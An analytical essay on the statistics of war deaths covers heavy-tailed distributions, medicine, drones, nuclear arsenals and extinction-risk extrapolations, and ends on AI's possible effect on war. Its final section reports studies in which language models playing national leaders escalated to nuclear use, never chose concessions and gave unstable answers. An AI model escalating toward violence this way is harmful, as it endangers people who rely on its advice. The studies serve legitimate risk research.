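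Armies also take time to adapt to new weapons. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the US Army by Dupuy's research group, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, puts the usual delay between introducing a weapon and fully absorbing it into tactics at about 20 years. One sign that an army has adapted is that its own casualties fall. In an annex to the report, *Effect of Increased Weapon Lethality on the Conduct of War*, Ropp calls the pace of change "almost glacial". If a new weapon makes war deadlier only until armies adapt, about six large interstate wars would occur in that time at the historical rate, far too few for the effect to show up in an estimate of α.

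### Fewer deaths per wound

Better medicine lowers the number of deaths without making war less violent. *Dead Wrong?* (Fazal 2014) argues that researchers who infer a decline of war from falling battle deaths are partly measuring better medicine. *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, also by Fazal, says that armies historically had about three wounded for every soldier killed, while countries such as the United States now have close to ten. The ratio has risen because of healthier recruits, antibiotics and better surgery, evacuation by helicopter, and body armour.

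When three soldiers are wounded for each one killed, a quarter of those hit die. When ten are wounded for each one killed, one in 11 dies, so the same number of hits causes 2.75 times fewer deaths. If this applied to every war, all death tolls would shrink by the same factor. With Clauset's α of 1.53, wars above any given death toll would become about 40% rarer, and α would stay the same.

The change would also lower the apparent onset rate. A war that would once have caused 2,000 battle deaths would now cause about 730, too few for the Correlates of War list. Fazal argues more generally that wars that meet a fixed threshold of 1,000 deaths today are more violent than those that met it in 1820.

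However, medicine probably explains little of the long peace. In the figures from Dupuy and colleagues, 69% of American soldiers hit in the Mexican War survived, compared with 73% in the Second World War, 78% in Korea and 76% in Vietnam. The overall rate changed slowly because about a fifth of those hit died at once and 65% had wounds they would almost certainly have survived anyway. Among the remaining 15%, survival rose from under a quarter to about three-quarters. The ratio of wounded to killed moved towards ten to one mostly after Vietnam, in American wars with few American deaths. Fazal notes that poorer countries, where most wars now take place, have benefited less from better medicine.

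The greatest medical gain has been in preventing deaths outside battle, which counts of battle deaths exclude. For every 100 American soldiers killed in battle in the Mexican War, another 730 died of other causes, mainly disease. In the Second World War, the figure for ground forces was 36.

Medicine could even fatten the tail if it reduces death tolls by a larger share in small wars than in large ones. A rich army fighting a weak enemy can fly its wounded to a hospital within an hour, but in a very large war, hospitals may be full and helicopters may not survive near the front.

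### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows both dispersion and the limits of medical evacuation. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that small drones were responsible for 60% to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment, and that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera, failed to reach it.

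A weapon's share of the damage does not show how much it added to the total. Ukraine used drones partly because it was short of artillery shells, so drones may have killed many soldiers whom shells would otherwise have killed. Both armies also adapted much as Dupuy would have predicted, by holding the front with small, scattered groups in hidden positions.

Drones also make it dangerous to collect the wounded, because they can attack individual vehicles and stretcher parties many kilometres behind the front. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including up to 325,000 killed. That is about 2.7 wounded or missing for each soldier killed, close to Fazal's historical ratio and far below ten to one. But poor Russian medical care and infantry assaults with heavy losses could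 also explain the low ratio, which doesn't separate drone injuries from others.

Drones might affect the tail more by prolonging the war than by killing more people per day. The same think tank found that Russia's main offensives were advancing only tens of metres a day. If constant surveillance prevents either side from winning a decisive battle, the war is less likely to end in any given year, which would lower α. One war is too little evidence to test this, and Russia and Ukraine might have reached a stalemate without drones, as the armies of 1915 did.

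### Larger populations and larger armies

Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, examined how population, army size and deaths are related, in societies ranging from small groups of foragers to modern states. They fitted power laws of the form

W = K · P^X and C = M · W^Y

where P is a society's population, W the number of people it commits to fighting, and C the number killed. K and M are constants. These exponents describe how one quantity grows with another, so they are not comparable with α.

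Across 12,870 yearly records of states since the 19th century, army size rose with population to the power of 0.98, or almost in proportion. In conflicts involving states, deaths rose with force size to the power of 1.21, so a force ten times as large suffered about 16 times as many deaths, or 1.6 times as many per soldier.

Army size and war deaths affect each other. A government whose war is going badly calls up more men, and a long war both draws in more soldiers and kills more of them. Oka and colleagues count everyone involved over a whole conflict, so their second relationship partly reflects these effects.

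Population growth matters much more in total war than in smaller wars. In the two world wars, a country's deaths rose with its population to the power 0.82, while smaller American and British conflicts showed no clear relationship. Population limits how many people a country could lose, but most wars come nowhere near that limit. Population growth could therefore make the biggest wars deadlier without changing ordinary ones, which would fatten the tail.

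If every war's toll had instead grown with world population to the power 0.82, a sixfold rise in population would have multiplied tolls by about 4.3 and made wars above any given size 2.2 times as common. Clauset's stable record would then mean that something else had cut the risk by more than half. But Oka and colleagues measured the populations of individual countries, so the exponent may not apply to world population. Much of the world's growth took place in countries that fought no large interstate war, and the number of states also grew.

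In *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017), the anthropologist Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt question whether states are less violent than small societies. They compared 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, 19 countries in the First World War and 22 in the Second. Among both chimpanzees and humans, the share killed each year was smaller in larger populations. They argue that people in large societies are less likely to die in war because of the size of their society, not because they are more peaceful.

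Steven Pinker objected in *Scientific American* that total deaths in the study's First World War data fell with population, and that its conclusions went far beyond what the data could support. The study compares the average person's risk, so it offers little evidence about whether the largest wars have become relatively more common.

### Mass armies after 1789

The best statistical evidence for a fatter tail points to a change in how states raised armies. *Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) covers 118 wars from 1495 to 1997 that involved at least one major power. For wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, the survival exponent fell from 0.65 before the French Revolution of 1789 to 0.35 afterwards (α fell from 1.65 to 1.35). The probability of a difference this large by chance was 0.0045.

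They had chosen 1789 on theoretical grounds but also checked other dates by comparing the 75 years before and after each. The difference was significant at the 5% level only for dates between 1780 and 1790.

Cederman and colleagues attribute this to nationalism. Kings had relied on mercenaries and professional soldiers, who were expensive and hard to replace. Revolutionary France called on its citizens to defend the nation and raised a mass army, and its enemies eventually copied it. Each country's mobilisation frightened its neighbours, which made it easier for them to mobilise in turn. In their mathematical model, stronger feedback of this kind produces a fatter tail.

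Counting the wars in their list shows where the change in the exponent comes from.

| Battle deaths | Wars, 1495–1788 | Per century | Wars, 1789–1997 | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 53 | 18.0 | 19 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 or more | 10 | 3.4 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 million or more | 2 | 0.7 | 5 | 2.4 |

Wars with more than a million battle deaths became over three times as frequent, though this is based on very few wars. But much of the fall in α came from moderately large wars becoming rarer. The list has 43 wars with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths before 1789 and only nine afterwards. The median war in the list also shrank, from 18,000 battle deaths to 9,500. Mass mobilisation might explain why the worst wars grew, but not obviously why moderately large ones became rarer.

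The same pattern helps reconcile the result with *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), which finds that European wars were more common and on average bloodier before the French Revolution. The paper also argues that wars were less frequent when military methods favoured attackers. Together, the two studies suggest that wars can become rarer while the worst of them grow larger.

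Cederman and colleagues tried to rule out technology by dividing each war's deaths by world economic output per person, and the exponent still fell after 1789. The test is weak because output per person is a poor measure of weapons, and dividing by it assumes that deaths rise in proportion to wealth. Their argument from timing is better. Historians usually date the effect of industry on warfare to the late 19th century, so railways and machine guns cannot have caused a change that began in the 1780s, although they may have helped to sustain it.

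This is the strongest case that technology lowered α, provided that methods of organisation count as technology. Cederman and colleagues call nationalism a technology of statecraft, and conscription also needs censuses, schools and tax offices. If only machines count, the change is evidence that something else lowered α. It came before Clauset's record begins in 1823, so it's compatible with a constant α since then.

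### Mass killing with simple weapons

Some of the deadliest events in history required little technology. The tolls below include deaths from famine and disease, so they are not comparable with battle deaths.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Wars of the Three Kingdoms era, China, 184–280 | Unknown, at most about 40 million | At most about 20% |
| Taiping Rebellion, China, 1850–1864 | 20 to 30 million | About 2% |
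| First World War | 15 to 20 million | About 1% |
| Second World War | 60 to 80 million | About 3% |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 | About 0.01% |

The figure for the Three Kingdoms era is the least certain. Chinese officials registered about 56 million people in 157 and 16 million in 280. Much of that drop of 40 million reflects people the later government could not count, including those who had fled and those whom local strongmen kept off the tax rolls. But if even a quarter of the missing died because of the wars, that was about 5% of the world's population at the time, a larger share than the Second World War killed.

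Estimates of the Taiping death toll are also rough, and some historians put it far above 30 million. The armies had muskets and cannon, and some Western arms late in the war, but most of the victims probably died of hunger and disease after fighting destroyed farms and food supplies. Technology had little to do with the size of the toll, which depended more on how many people lived in the war zone and how long the fighting lasted.

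A large share of a population can be killed quickly with mostly simple weapons. In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the murder of the Tutsi minority. The killers used mainly machetes and clubs, along with guns and grenades, and killed roughly 7% to 11% of the country's population in about 100 days, or 5,000 to 8,000 people a day. The organisers relied on radio broadcasts, roadblocks, identity cards that recorded ethnicity, and officials who could order ordinary people to take part.

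Technology may still affect the upper limit, because each of these cases took place within one country or region. Killing a comparable share of people on every continent with machetes would require millions of willing killers.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons remove the need for millions of killers and undermine the main defence that Dupuy thought had kept battlefield deaths in check. On his index, a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of those dropped on Japan, scores 49 million. A one-megaton bomb scores 695 million, almost 600 times the score of the 155 mm gun.

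The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization proposed that an army should occupy at least one square mile for every million points on the index. By that rule, a hundred one-megaton weapons would require an army to spread over about 180,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Syria. An army of 100,000 would then have about one soldier for every two square kilometres and could hardly fight, and cities can't spread out at all.

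The organisation also warned against assuming that armies would adapt to nuclear weapons because they had adapted to crossbows and machine guns. It found no historical law guaranteeing this, and treated strategic nuclear weapons as the one clear case of a new weapon changing the balance of power by itself.

The first nuclear attacks killed people on a scale that conventional bombing had already reached. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. In March 1945, American bombers had killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with conventional firebombs. The great increase in destructive capacity came later, with hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and arsenals of thousands of warheads.

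The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, of which 9,614 were in military stockpiles for potential use. About 2,100 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Russia and the United States own almost 90% of all warheads. The total has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but this has done little to limit the worst case, because a few thousand warheads are enough to destroy every major city in the countries involved. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

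Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the possible deaths from nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons and kill 27 million people directly. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons kill 360 million people directly. Smoke from burning cities then blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and more than 5 billion people starve within two years.

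The direct deaths depend mainly on how many weapons hit cities. The famine estimate is much less certain, because it assumes that international food trade stops and depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional war in 2018 and found that far less soot would rise that high.

The direct deaths from a nuclear war alone would raise the practical upper limit on war deaths to several times the toll of the Second World War. But most of them might not appear in the main data on war sizes, because the Correlates of War project counts only soldiers. A nuclear war that killed 300 million civilians and a million soldiers would appear slightly smaller than the Korean War in the list used by Cederman and colleagues.

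Nuclear weapons may also have made great-power wars less common. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since Chinese and American troops fought in Korea. Fear of escalation probably limits the spread of other wars. The United States and its allies have armed Ukraine since 2022 but have not sent troops to fight Russia.

The evidence that nuclear weapons caused the peace among great powers is suggestive at best. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two states with nuclear weapons were much less likely to go to war with each other, but Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in 2015 and found no significant difference between these pairs and others. Few pairs of states both have nuclear weapons, and one such pair, India and Pakistan, fought a small war in 1999. The peace among great powers also coincided with American alliances, growing trade and fresh memories of two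 world wars. Particular crises provide better direct evidence. Leaders on both sides of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 said that fear of nuclear war made them hold back, although nuclear missiles had also caused the crisis.

Expected deaths fall if wars start less often, but rise if the largest possible wars become deadlier. The Second World War killed about 65 million people. If its nuclear equivalent would kill 360 million, deterrence has to make such wars about 5.5 times as rare to keep expected deaths the same. If the famine estimate of 5 billion deaths is right, deterrence has to make them nearly 80 times as rare.

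Deterrence could prevent wars that kill a few million soldiers, but its failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. In the years before such a failure, the tail would appear to have become thinner. The combined effect would not resemble a simple change in α.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki, but this is little evidence of how likely nuclear war is. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44% if the risk were 1% every year, and 92% if it were 0.1%.

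## Can the tail be extended to wars larger than any on record?

The largest war in the data is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. To estimate the chance of a larger one, researchers have to assume that a curve fitted to smaller wars continues past that point. Some have extended the curve to the size of the world's population to estimate the probability that war will cause human extinction.

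### One war in 200

In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller used a power law to estimate that one war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and that 3 in 10,000 would kill 8 billion people. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin applied these estimates to the 77 years that were left until 2100 when they wrote. If a war begins every two years on average, about 38.5 wars would begin in that time. The chance that none of them is at least twice as deadly as the Second World War is 0.995^38.5, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. The same calculation gives a chance of about 1.2% for a war that kills 8 billion people.

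Clauset's fit gives almost the same results. With an α of 1.53, one war in 165 would be twice as deadly as the Second World War and 3.3 in 10,000 would reach 8 billion battle deaths. Clauset estimated a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years, but did not extrapolate to 8 billion.

Clare gave some weight to the view that war has become less dangerous since 1945, which lowered the final estimate slightly, to 0.95% over 77 years. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, an online essay that disputes the estimate, Vasco Grilo calculates that this is equivalent to 0.0124% a year.

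Battle deaths include only combatants, so a war with 8 billion battle deaths would require everyone on Earth to be a soldier. If one civilian dies for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone. Halving the number of battle deaths required raises the chance of such a war by a factor of 2^0.53, or 1.44.

Small errors in the exponent α change the result much more. The chance that a war reaches 8 billion battle deaths is 3.3 in 10,000 at the estimated α, 8.8 in 10,000 if α is one standard error lower (1.46), and 1.3 in 10,000 if it is one standard error higher (1.60). The chance varies by a factor of 50 between two standard errors below the estimate and two above.

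### Cirillo and Taleb's upper limit

Cirillo and Taleb wanted to know the average toll of a large conflict, not the chance of extinction. Their method keeps the heavy tail but caps the death toll at the world population.

Their data cover 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They first scaled every death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War's 73 million dead, including civilians, became 228 million. The 38 million they list for China's Three Kingdoms wars became 1.35 billion.

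Next, they transformed each scaled toll Y with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where H is the upper limit of 7.2 billion and L is the threshold of 145,000 deaths. The formula hardly changes small tolls but stretches those near the limit. The Second World War moves from 228 to 231 million and the Three Kingdoms wars from 1.35 to 1.50 billion. A conflict that killed half of humanity would move from 3.6 to 5 billion, and one that killed everyone would move to infinity. The transformed tolls therefore have no upper limit, and standard extreme-value methods apply to them.

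Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the share of conflicts that exceed the threshold by at least w is

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. They estimated a ξ of 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. For the original tolls, without scaling or transformation, ξ was 1.50 for the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths.

Finally, they reversed the transformation and calculated the mean that the curve implies, which they call the shadow mean. This is the corrected average of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the plain average. With a threshold of 50,000, it was almost three times the plain average.

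The estimate of a very heavy tail is robust. When Cirillo and Taleb resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. Using different historians' estimates of the death tolls also barely changed ξ.

The shadow mean is much less certain. With σ held fixed, raising ξ by one standard error raises the mean by more than a third. Lowering ξ by two standard errors cuts the mean roughly in half, which would remove the gap between the shadow mean and the plain average.

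The curve also implies that about one in 440 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least half of humanity, and that 30% of those would kill at least 99%. No data can check these figures, because the deadliest conflict in the data, the Three Kingdoms wars, killed 19% of the world's population, and even that estimate is probably too high. The 30% comes from the shape of the transformation, which Cirillo and Taleb chose for mathematical convenience.

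### Where the curves separate

To reach 8 billion battle deaths, a researcher must extend the curve to a war 481 times as large as the Second World War. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object that the forecast depends mainly on which curve the researcher picked. They extended a power law, a lognormal and a generalized gamma beyond the largest war since 1945. The curves looked equally plausible over the post-war data but differed greatly for larger wars.

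The table below compares Clauset's power law with two lognormal curves for wars above the threshold. All three have the same average logarithm, so fitting a power law to a large sample from any of them would give an α of 1.53.

| Curve | Expected wars as deadly as the Second World War, 1823–2003 | Chance that a war is twice as deadly | Chance that a war reaches 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.83 | 1 in 165 | 1 in 3,000 |
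| Lognormal, slight bend | 0.46 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Lognormal, stronger bend | 0.25 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 560,000 |

One war of that size occurred, and even under the last curve the chance of at least one was 22%, so the record can't rule out any of the three curves. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 4.5 for a war twice as deadly as the Second World War, and by a factor of 185 for a war with 8 billion deaths.

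### What might stop a war from growing?

The data can't show whether the tail bends, so researchers have looked for reasons why it should. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky (2004), in *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals*, examined the deadliest tenth of the wars in the Correlates of War data and concluded that they follow a steeper curve than wars in general. To explain this, they suggest that as a war drags on and draws in more of the population, people press their government to end it, as Germans did with strikes and a naval mutiny towards the end of the First World War. They also suggest that wars are limited by the number of states that can join and the number of fronts that commanders can manage at once.

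Their evidence is better for civil wars than for international ones. The survival exponent was 1.09 for the 11 largest civil wars but 0.55 for the 13 largest international wars. The second figure is almost the same as Clauset's 0.53 for all large interstate wars, so it shows no steepening of the tail among the largest wars. Clauset and colleagues found a similar contrast between civil and interstate wars in their study of escalation.

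Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky also calculated a maximum size of 2.3 million battle deaths for civil wars. They used the size at which their fitted line predicts a single war, but that is roughly the largest war to expect in a record as long as theirs, and a longer record would have a larger one. The same method gave 25 to 30 years as the longest gap to expect between the starts of very large international wars. The last such war on their list, between Iran and Iraq, began in 1980. The next of similar size began in Ukraine in 2022, 42 years later.

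Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, raised a simpler objection to Clare's estimate, which is that a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of the population. Under a power law with an α of 1.53, 30% of the wars that kill 800 million people go on to kill 8 billion, just as 30% of those that kill a million go on to kill 10 million. But a war that had killed most of humanity would probably have destroyed the governments, armies and supply lines that kept it going. The survivors would include people in remote places whom nobody had a military reason to attack. If only 1% of the wars that killed 800 million went on to kill everyone, the estimated chance of extinction would fall by a factor of 30.

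Whether a war causes extinction also depends on how fast it kills. In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo observes that the world's population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War. A war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not cause extinction if enough children were born in the meantime.

### A possible war and a probable one

Clare and Martin argue that technological limits no longer prevent a war from killing everyone. The Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's population, but its armies had no means of threatening all of humanity. States now have nuclear missiles, and may in future have engineered diseases and large numbers of autonomous weapons. Clare and Martin therefore see no good reason to set an upper limit on war deaths below the world's population.

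Removing the limit makes extinction possible but doesn't establish how probable it is. The power law's estimate of 3 in 10,000 comes from how often wars with 10,000 deaths grew into wars with 100,000 or a million. The chance of a famine after a nuclear war depends on other things, such as how many cities burn and whether countries keep trading food, so the two probabilities would match only by coincidence.

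Their argument also weakens the case for extrapolating at all. If technology limited wars in the 19th century but doesn't now, wars from the two periods come from different distributions, and a curve fitted to both could overestimate or underestimate the tail for modern wars. Clare later similarly argued against Grilo that new weapons and globalisation had shifted the distribution before the Second World War and have shifted it again since. Clare thinks estimates that ignore these shifts are probably too low. But as Grilo replied, the same changes could have made wars rarer, through trade or deterrence.

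### Fitting 111 curves

Grilo tested how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of distribution. The data were yearly battle deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population. Grilo fitted all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library to the worst tenth of the years, and assumed that soldiers make up half of the dead.

| Curve | Yearly chance that war causes extinction |
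|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122% |
| Generalized Pareto | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | About 1 in 16 trillion |
| Highest among the 102 curves with a close fit | 15.7% |

The power law gives almost exactly Clare's estimate, although Grilo fitted it to years instead of whole wars. The best generalized Pareto curve has an upper limit below the world population, so it gives extinction a probability of zero. The highest estimate, 15.7% per year, can't be right, because at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving the two centuries that the data cover.

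Grilo prefers the median, but the fits behind it are weak evidence. The worst tenth of 199 years is only about 20 years, and 12 of them were in the two world wars, so they are far from independent. Grilo also fitted the curves to a histogram with as many bars as the square root of the number of data points, which would mean four or five bars. Many different curves can match so few bars closely. Clauset, who commented on a draft, judged overall that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science" and warned that a close match of this kind does not show a good fit for heavy-tailed data.

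Clare accepted that the original estimate was too high but thought Grilo's was far too low, given today's nuclear arsenals and wars. Much of their disagreement was about how to combine the curves. The average risk across the 33 best-fitting curves is about 1 in 9 trillion. Adding the next curve, which gives a risk of about 0.02%, raises the average to more than 6 in a million. Grilo thought it unreasonable for one curve to have so much influence.

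But an expected risk should weight each curve by the probability that it is right. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Grilo's power law holds all the way to extinction, and that the risk is zero otherwise, should put the yearly risk at about 0.001%. Taking the median would reduce that to zero. The 10% is a judgement, though, and the death tolls are almost no help in choosing it.

### Power laws for biological catastrophes

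Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wanted a rough estimate of extinction risk so they could compare the value of reducing it with that of preventing smaller attacks. For terrorism they used the exponent from the 19 chemical and biological attacks that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied, and for war they used Cederman's estimate.

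| Step | Attacks | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Survival exponent | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Share of events that kill more than 5 billion | 0.000014 | 0.0001 |
| Events per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of these catastrophes due to biological weapons | All | 10% |
| Share of those that lead to extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1.4 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

The estimate for attacks extrapolates further beyond its data than the estimates for war do. Its exponent describes casualties, not deaths, and the largest of the 19 attacks, with about 5,000 casualties, used a nerve agent, which can't spread through a population as a disease can. An attack that killed 5 billion would be a million times as large. The exponent's standard error is 0.2, and within one standard error of the estimate, the share of attacks that reach 5 billion ranges from one in 800 to one in 6 million.

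The attack rate also doesn't fit the formula, which assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their rate of one a year from records that include hoaxes and failed attacks. One of their main sources lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the estimate by a factor of about 40.

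The estimate for wars has a mistake in the opposite direction. The formula starts the power law at a single death, but every war in the data had at least 1,000 deaths. Starting it at 1,000 raises the estimate by a factor of 17 (1,000^0.41).

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method naive and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They still consider the estimates conservative, because historical data leave out the main future danger, that new technology could make advanced biological weapons much easier to build.

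The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) that even these low estimates have little credible support. His main target is the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in 30. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's higher power-law estimate is about one in 7,000 per century, more than 200 times lower, though Ord's category is broader than extinction because it includes a permanent collapse of civilisation.

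Ord suggests that past death tolls from biological weapons may follow a power law, in which case the small number of deaths so far would not be very reassuring. But Ord's estimate mostly concerns weapons that don't exist yet, so past attacks can neither support nor refute it. A detailed account of how someone could build and spread such a weapon, which Thorstad demands, would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the power law's exponent.

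### How far the extinction estimate moves

The table below starts from Clauset's power law with one war every two years, and counts a war as extinction-level if it causes 8 billion battle deaths. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, except the two from Grilo, which use yearly deaths.

| What changes | Assumption | Yearly chance of an extinction-level war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Power law with α = 1.53 | 1 in 6,000 |
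| Exponent | α = 1.46 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Exponent | α = 1.60 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Exponent | α = 1.67, equivalent to Cirillo and Taleb's ξ of 1.50 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Civilian deaths | One civilian dies for every soldier | 1 in 4,200 |
| Distribution | Lognormal, slight bend | 1 in 86,000 |
| Distribution | Lognormal, stronger bend | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Distribution | Median of 100 curves (Grilo) | 1 in 16 trillion |
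| Distribution | Generalized Pareto (Grilo) | 0 |
| Limit | Cirillo and Taleb's transformation with a limit of 8 billion, counting wars that kill at least 99% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Limit | Only 1% of wars that kill 800 million go on to kill everyone | 1 in 180,000 |
| Limit | No war can kill more than 90% of the population | 0 |

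## What can these data say about catastrophes involving AI?

AI could contribute to mass death in three ways. It could change how wars start, escalate or end. It could give small groups the means to kill on a scale that only states can reach today. AI systems could also cause mass death themselves, whether or not anyone intended it.

War records are relevant to wars changed by AI, because governments would still be fighting them, with much the same reasons to escalate or stop. Terrorism records are partly relevant to attacks by small groups using AI, since they show how often small groups have attempted mass killing and how far they got with older tools. Neither kind of record contains an event in which an AI system killed large numbers of people by itself.

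### If violence grew 10% faster

In the growth model of war, the survival exponent is the rate at which wars end divided by the rate at which their death tolls grow. Suppose AI raised the growth rate by 10%, for example by shortening the time between finding a target and striking it, and wars ended at the same rate as before. An interstate war's death toll would then grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2.5, and the survival exponent would fall from 0.53 to 0.48.

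| Battle deaths | Chance that a given war reaches this size now | With 10% faster growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9% | 4.9% | 1.3 |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 0.88% | 1.27% | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 0.033% | 0.065% | 2.0 |

In these figures, the number of wars that reach Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths stays the same. We would expect a war on the scale of the Second World War every 149 years instead of every 217. The last row depends on extending the power law far beyond any recorded war, so the doubling is more believable than either percentage.

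Researchers could not reliably detect this change from war deaths. Comparing two equal periods with the usual 80% power would require about 1,900 large wars in each, or some 6,700 years per period at the past rate. But the record from before AI is fixed at 51 large wars, which leaves a standard error of 0.07 on α, larger than the shift of 0.05. Even with unlimited observations of later wars, a comparison with that record would detect the change only about 10% of the time.

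The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If AI raised both the growth rate and the stopping rate of wars by 10%, the exponent would not change. If it raised the growth rate by 10% and the stopping rate by 20%, wars on the scale of the Second World War would become about 30% rarer. AI could make wars stop sooner, because Clauset and colleagues mention research suggesting that states settle once they have learned from the fighting who is likely to win, and better analysis might let them learn this earlier.

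AI could also change how often wars start, but the onset rate would have to rise by about 45% to add as many wars of that size as 10% faster growth would.

### AI models in simulated crises

Nobody has measured AI's effect on the growth rate of a real war, so the nearest evidence comes from simulations with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five models direct the foreign policy of invented countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

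Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the two sides simultaneously chose moves ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in about three-quarters of cases, counting each side of each game separately. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, but a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war.

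Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear rung in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

The ladder included eight concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing, though the models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. If leaders followed advice like this in a real war, it could both speed up the killing and make the war harder to end, and either would fatten the tail. But losing had no consequences for the models outside the game, and every game had to have a winner.

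A different kind of test gave much lower rates of nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They varied the countries and wording and asked each question five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

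The gap between under 2% and three-quarters is probably mostly because one test consisted of a single question, while the other gave a model many turns against an opponent that was also escalating. Neither rate is a suitable input for the growth model. A more useful comparison would be whether leaders advised by AI escalate more than leaders without it, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier wargame about a US-China crisis, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

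The most useful result from Jensen and colleagues may be that the models' answers were unstable. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. In the random-growth model of war, bigger swings in intensity fatten the tail even when rises and falls balance out. An AI adviser that recommends restraint on one run and a nuclear threat on the next, given identical facts, could add such swings without being aggressive on average.

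Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced these results, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says no method exists for verifying whether a model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use.

### The report about a Chinese ship

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI can still influence what those humans believe. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could start one by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

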